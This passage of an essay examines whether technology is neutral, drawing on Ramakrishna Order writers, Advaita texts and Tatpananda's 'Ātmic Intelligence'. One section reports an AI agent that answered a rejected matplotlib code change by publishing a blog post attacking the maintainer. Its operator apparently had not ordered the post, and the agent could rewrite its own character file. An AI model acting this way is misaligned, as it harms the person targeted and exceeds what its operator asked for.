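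The best-known example against the idea that technology is neutral comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that low bridges on the way to the Long Island beaches were meant to keep out poorer people, many of them Black, who came by bus. *The Public Thing*, a paper on the politics of artefacts, notes that his account was factually wrong.

Recent litigation over social media provides better evidence. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury reached that verdict in March 2026, in the case of a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Her lawyers argued that the companies had made both addictive on purpose, and the companies replied that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. Meta appealed in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's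 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August it agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement doesn't prove anything about design, and one verdict under appeal doesn't settle the science, but the jury did hear the argument that the harm had other causes and was not persuaded by it.

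Atmarupananda could reasonably reply that makers have characters too. If an app traps attention because its designers wanted it to, the fault still lies in human character, but the designers' rather than the user's. This reply fits his complaint about science and education, and it keeps his main claim that character comes first. But it gives up the statement that "Tools are neutral", since a tool would then carry its maker's purposes to users who don't share them. As remedies, silence and manual work may help the user, but someone would also have to reform the designers or restrain them by law, and his rules are all for users.

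### An agent that chose its own steps

AI agents, programs that carry out a task by choosing their own steps, are harder to regard as neutral tools. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET in 2017, suggested that the neutrality view is tempting because some human has always shared the praise or blame for what a technology does. He thought the view would fail if a technology had its own agency. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes the related point that treating AI as a tool keeps responsibility with humans, but increasingly autonomous systems put this view in doubt.

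A case from February 2026 shows the difficulty. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded at the time. The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He called the project a "social experiment".

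In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent produced the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. One reason is that the attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night, according to an earlier post on the blog. The operator said he usually sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

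The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", told it "Don't stand down", and also told it not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file called for attacks on anyone. The file invited the agent to revise it, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines had entered. (An Advaitin would object to the name. A set of dispositions belongs to the mind, not to the Ātman.)

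Whether the agent was conscious makes no difference here. Advaitins hold that an instrument can reason and decide without any awareness of its own, so they can't infer from a machine's lack of consciousness that it is as neutral as a shovel. The reply about makers' characters also fits this case less neatly, because the operator switched between models from several companies and the agent may have rewritten part of its own character file. Several people contributed to the result, and quite possibly none of them intended it.

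Atmarupananda could still answer that carelessness is a fault of character. He says proper use of a tool includes "focus and attention while using it", and the operator failed badly by that standard. He could add that the *buddhi* gets its autonomy only after training and purification, whereas this agent got it at the start. Both answers seem right about the operator. But people run agents largely so that they don't have to pay attention, and the 2015 editorial praised technology for taking over tasks that distract the mind from spiritual practice. An operator who watched every step would meet Atmarupananda's standard but save much less time.

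## "Ātmic Intelligence" set against artificial intelligence: the August 2026 essay

Atmarupananda and Chidekananda wrote about phones and the web, and offered rules for using them. In *AI Atmic Intelligence*, Swami Tatpananda also appeals to character, but he writes about AI and coins the term "Ātmic Intelligence" for what he thinks it lacks. eSamskriti, which reprinted the essay, describes him as a monk of the Order serving at Ramakrishna Math, Hyderabad. That centre runs an Institute of Human Excellence, according to Belur Math's *Ramakrishna Math, Hyderabad*, and Tatpananda often uses the phrase "human excellence".

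Tatpananda begins with algorithms that decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed or parole, decisions once left to human conscience. He finds the technology powerful but without "an inner compass". As a corrective, he proposes Ātmic Intelligence, or ĀI, "the light of the Self" that grounds and integrates every other form of intelligence. He acknowledges that the term is "not a classical phrase but a contemporary formulation". Ten months earlier, a blog post, *Atma vs. Algorithm* (2025), had already drawn a similar contrast between the Ātman and "Algorithmic Intelligence".

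### The mind of the mind

In the Kena Upanishad, a pupil asks what directs the mind and the senses. The teacher answers that it is the ear of the ear and the mind of the mind, and that eye, speech and mind cannot reach it. Tatpananda quotes both verses (1.2–3) and identifies this director as the Ātman. He concludes that the senses know nothing by themselves, and that consciousness is not a by-product of thinking, because people are aware of their thoughts only by its light. This is a scriptural version of the argument that awareness is never an object, and it is open to the same doubts.

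In his commentary on the verse, which Sastri (1905) translated in *Kena Upanishad with Shankara's Commentary*, Shankara also argues that things that work in combination exist for the use of something else, as a house exists for somebody to live in, so the ear, the mind and the rest must serve something distinct from them. In his account, this director does no work of its own, unlike a person mowing, but without its light the mind could not will or determine anything. Tatpananda agrees that without the Ātman "the mind cannot think".

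That position is awkward for someone contrasting the Ātman with AI. Computer programs now compare options, settle on one and act on it. If they do this without the light of the Ātman, then the light isn't needed for those functions. An Advaitin could answer that the Ātman is everywhere and so lights up the computer too, but then AI would no longer lack what ĀI is supposed to supply. Or the Advaitin could say that programs only imitate thinking, which seems closer to Tatpananda's view, since he contrasts illumination with "mere computation". But then nothing a program does, however well, could count as evidence that it thinks.

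Tatpananda takes from Vivekananda the idea that real intelligence comes from within. Vivekananda called education "the manifestation of the perfection already in man", and his lectures on Raja Yoga distinguished the mind's lower faculties from higher states reached through meditation. Tatpananda draws the practical side from Swami Ranganathananda, a later monk of the Order who wrote on education and science, and quotes his teaching that when the Ātman shines through, "knowledge becomes wisdom, and power becomes service". Someone who has realised the Self should show it in strength of character, creative thought and compassionate action.

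It is worth checking these quotations before repeating them. Tatpananda gives the words about power and service in two versions and cites the same page for both. He also says that Ranganathananda counted the use of AI as lower knowledge in a 1968 book. The mention of AI is almost certainly Tatpananda's own addition.

### A source, a sum and a quotient

Tatpananda borrows three measures of human excellence from modern psychology. IQ covers clear thinking, the emotional quotient (EQ) covers emotional maturity, and the spiritual quotient (SQ) covers a sense of purpose and of something beyond oneself. He adds a fourth, the Ātmic Quotient (ĀQ), for the discovery of the Self, and defines Ātmic Intelligence as the "integral intelligence" derived from unifying all four. The psychology is less settled than his account suggests. IQ tests are well established, but psychologists still argue about whether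 emotional intelligence is a separate ability, and spiritual intelligence has much less standing.

By this point the term has several meanings, and whether a clever swindler has ĀI depends on which one is used. If ĀI is the light of the Self, he has it in full, because the Ātman is the same in everyone. If ĀI shines only when a person has realised the Self and expresses it in life, as Tatpananda also says, the swindler has none. If it is a combination of quotients, he presumably has some because of his IQ. The term can guide technology only in a sense that excludes the swindler.

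The definitions are also circular. If ĀI grounds the other kinds of intelligence, it can't also be derived from them. And ĀQ, which Tatpananda calls "the highest intelligence", seems to be ĀI itself, listed as one of its own components. He could avoid this by calling the source the Ātman and using "Ātmic Intelligence" only for the condition of a person whose thought, feeling and conduct all reflect it. But ĀI would then be a state of mind and character, which some people have and others lack, and no longer "a new name for an eternal truth".

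The term "quotient" raises a further problem. An IQ score compares one test-taker with others, so it needs something measurable that varies between people. The Ātman doesn't vary, and according to the verses Tatpananda quotes, the mind can't reach it. Two verses later, in Sastri's translation, the Upanishad describes Brahman as "What one cannot think with the mind". A tester could measure the patience or kindness that is supposed to follow from realisation, but EQ and SQ already cover those. Tatpananda proposes no test and probably means ĀQ only as a figure of speech.

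### Three claims about AI

Tatpananda runs together three claims:

- AI is not conscious.
- AI lacks wisdom and compassion.
- AI needs guidance from people who have them.

He asserts that AI "cannot penetrate consciousness", but it isn't clear what "penetrate" means here. If he means that AI has no experiences, the Kena verses don't support him, because they are about what lies behind a mind, not about which things have minds. If he means that AI cannot grasp the Ātman, the verses do support him, but according to them the human mind can't grasp it either.

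He introduces wisdom and compassion with questions, such as "Can they experience compassion?", and then answers no without arguing for it. If AI isn't conscious, it certainly can't feel compassion. But an Advaitin has no obvious reason to deny that an unconscious instrument could be wise, in the sense of judging well, because in Advaita the insentient *buddhi* does the judging and the Ātman only witnesses (*Atma vs. Algorithm* calls it "the observer, not the operator"). Tatpananda would have to show that existing systems judge badly. He opens with algorithms that decide on loans and parole, but he doesn't describe any bad decisions they made or compare them with the bankers and parole boards who used to decide.

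The closest he comes to giving a reason is to say that AI remains "bound by programming and data", which he regards as products of human knowledge. This is loosely true of any program, much as people are bound by their genes and upbringing. But if he means that AI can do only what people have put into it, he is wrong. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became stronger at the board game Go than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. And the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh six months before the essay came out apparently did so without being told to.

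The attack was hardly wise, so it doesn't refute Tatpananda on that point. It strengthens his warning, because a system that does things nobody asked for needs more supervision than one strictly bound by its programming.

The need for guidance is the only one of these claims that he really argues for. He writes that knowledge without wisdom can be destructive, and gives the example of nuclear power, which can provide light or annihilate. AI without ĀI, he warns, may likewise serve greed and violence and increase inequality. This comparison doesn't depend on any view about consciousness, since people want wise control over reactors without supposing that reactors are conscious. If an AI were conscious, it would still need guidance, as people do, so even a physicalist who expects conscious machines could accept the warning. An AI whose judgement was reliably better than its users' would be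 a more serious difficulty for him.

The nuclear example is less helpful in showing what the guidance should be. Much of the restraint on nuclear weapons has come from treaties, inspections and fear of retaliation, which were meant to work even when leaders were unwise. Tatpananda proposes nothing similar for AI.

### Lower and higher knowledge

Tatpananda also draws on the Mundaka Upanishad, which divides knowledge into lower (*aparā vidyā*) and higher (*parā vidyā*), the knowledge by which a person realises the Imperishable. He writes that AI belongs to the lower kind and Ātmic Intelligence to the higher.

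The category of lower knowledge is very broad. Ranganathananda's *Introduction to The Message of the Upanishads*, posted online in 2012, includes science, art, literature, politics and economics in it, and even the Vedas and all other sacred books. A chatbot's summary of the Kena Upanishad and a monk's essay about it are both lower knowledge, so the label isn't specific to AI.

Ranganathananda also writes that when science and religion disagree about anything within the field of the senses, science always takes precedence. He quotes Shankara's remark that a hundred scriptural statements cannot make fire cold. By that rule, anyone who wants to know what AI systems can do should test them.

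Tatpananda cites verse 11 of the Isha Upanishad to show that people need both kinds of knowledge. The verse says that whoever knows *vidyā* and *avidyā* together crosses death by *avidyā* and attains immortality by *vidyā*. The words usually mean "knowledge" and "ignorance", which makes the verse puzzling, since ignorance doesn't seem likely to help anyone cross death. Tatpananda takes *avidyā* as lower knowledge, including the sciences and practical skills, and *vidyā* as realisation of the Ātman. Someone with only lower knowledge may master nature but remain spiritually bankrupt, while realisation alone may lead a person to neglect life's duties.

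Shankara, the most influential teacher of Advaita, read the verse differently. In his commentary (Wisdom Library, *Verse 9-18*), *avidyā* means ritual action, such as the fire offering called *agnihotra*, and *vidyā* means meditation on deities. On this reading, the verse is for people who want to continue an active life, and the immortality it promises, becoming one with the deity, is "only relative".

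Shankara considers whether *vidyā* here means knowledge of the Self, and rejects the idea. He argues that such knowledge cannot exist alongside ignorance in the same person, just as someone who has felt the heat of fire cannot go on thinking it cold. Besides, the Upanishad ends with a dying worshipper praying to be let in to Brahman, and someone who already knew the Self would have no need to ask. So Tatpananda has adopted an interpretation that Shankara explicitly ruled out.

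Tatpananda and Shankara also differ over the value of lower knowledge. Tatpananda says both kinds are necessary. In Sastri's (1905) translation, *Mundaka Upanishad with Shankara's Commentary*, Shankara calls lower knowledge ignorance that "ought to be dispelled". Yet the verse he is explaining says there are two kinds of knowledge to acquire, which is closer to Tatpananda's view.

This does not make Tatpananda's interpretation a blunder. According to Vivekavani's commentary *अन्धन्तमः प्रविशन्ति येऽविद्यामुपासते*, Vivekananda thought there was no need to torture the text as Shankara had, and the verses can refer to the Mundaka's two kinds of knowledge. *The Īśā Upaniṣad in a New Light* (2022), a handout for a Vedanta Society class, summarises another interpretation by the philosopher Sri Aurobindo, who took *vidyā* as awareness of unity and *avidyā* as awareness of multiplicity, and thought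 human perfection required both. In the first handout of the series, Medhananda (2022) quotes Aurobindo's opinion that Shankara's is "only one synthesis and interpretation of the Upanishads".

Shankara's own reading is strained in places. *Aho kauśalam apūrvam. Hermeneutical wrigglings about the Īśopaniṣad* (2012) quotes Jayatīrtha, a commentator from a rival school, mocking Shankara for turning a word in a neighbouring verse into its opposite. One can fairly fault Tatpananda, though, for writing "The Upanishad insists on the integration of both" as if nobody had disputed it.

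The Vivekavani commentary notes that someone who has directly perceived the Ātman will not thereby know Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, because inner and outer knowledge have to be pursued separately. By the same reasoning, a saint would not know why a parole algorithm gives certain prisoners a high score, so using Ātmic Intelligence to guide AI would also require somebody who understands the AI.

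### As advice to the people who use AI

Tatpananda's examples of ĀI in practice come from the Ramakrishna Mission. Its schools use smart classrooms, while teachers remind students that education means manifesting an inner perfection. Its hospitals use advanced diagnostics and telemedicine, but serve every patient as Narayana, a name of God. In cyclones and pandemics, its relief workers relied on modern logistics and communications and served food as an act of worship. It also holds Gita classes online to awaken values rather than to make money.

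He gives no places, dates or results for these examples, and does not say that anyone in them used AI. Still, they make his meaning clearer than his definitions do. The teachers and relief workers are presumably not all enlightened, so full realisation of the Self cannot be a condition for using technology well. They share an attitude to the people they serve. Read this way, the essay is moral teaching for users of AI, who should treat the person affected by a system as sacred and judge the system by whether it helps that person. This teaching does not depend on a theory of machine consciousness, and someone who doubts that there is an Ātman could follow most of it.

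Reverence would only partly help with the hospital beds in Tatpananda's opening paragraph. Suppose that software ranks two patients for one bed. Both are Narayana, so reverence doesn't tell the doctor which of them should have it. But a reverent doctor is more likely to look at the patient ranked second, notice that a test result is missing and override the ranking. She is also more likely to explain the decision to the family. These benefits depend on her having the time and authority to override the software, and Tatpananda doesn't discuss either.

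### Sengupta and the Singularity

Three years earlier, another of the Order's periodicals, the *Bulletin of the Ramakrishna Mission Institute of Culture*, printed a much stranger essay that starts from a similar contrast. In *The Future of Homo sapiens*, Partha Sarothy Sengupta (2023) wrote that science is captivated by intelligence while Vedanta emphasises consciousness. The essay abridges a lecture that Sengupta, an academic and management consultant, gave at the Institute in December 2022. Like Tatpananda, he cites Ranganathananda and thinks people look outward when they should look within.

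But Sengupta argues that nature gave humanity centuries to develop its awareness, that humanity failed, and that nature is now using human intelligence to produce a successor. He therefore welcomes the Singularity, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's name for a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Sengupta expects AI to equal human intelligence by the 2030s and exceed it by the 2040s, and he expects people to merge with it. He writes that nature "will do away with the human physical form".

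He gives no evidence that nature has any such plan, and even if the merger were inevitable, that wouldn't make it welcome. He himself warns that at least 600 million Indians may join what the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the "Useless Class", and that people with brain implants may treat everyone else as slaves. His remedy is a network of "Integrated Community Behaviour Hubs", which he barely describes.

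Sengupta also blurs the contrast he began with. He says tiny robots in the brain will raise "the level of intelligence or consciousness", treating the two as the same, though Advaita distinguishes them. An implant would belong to the physical body and might help the mind think faster, but it would bring nobody closer to the Ātman. Sengupta partly recognizes this. He says the merger is inevitable because people are unaware of the Brahman within them, and predicts that in the age it brings, the inner "Unknown Man" of Vedanta "will remain forever elusive".
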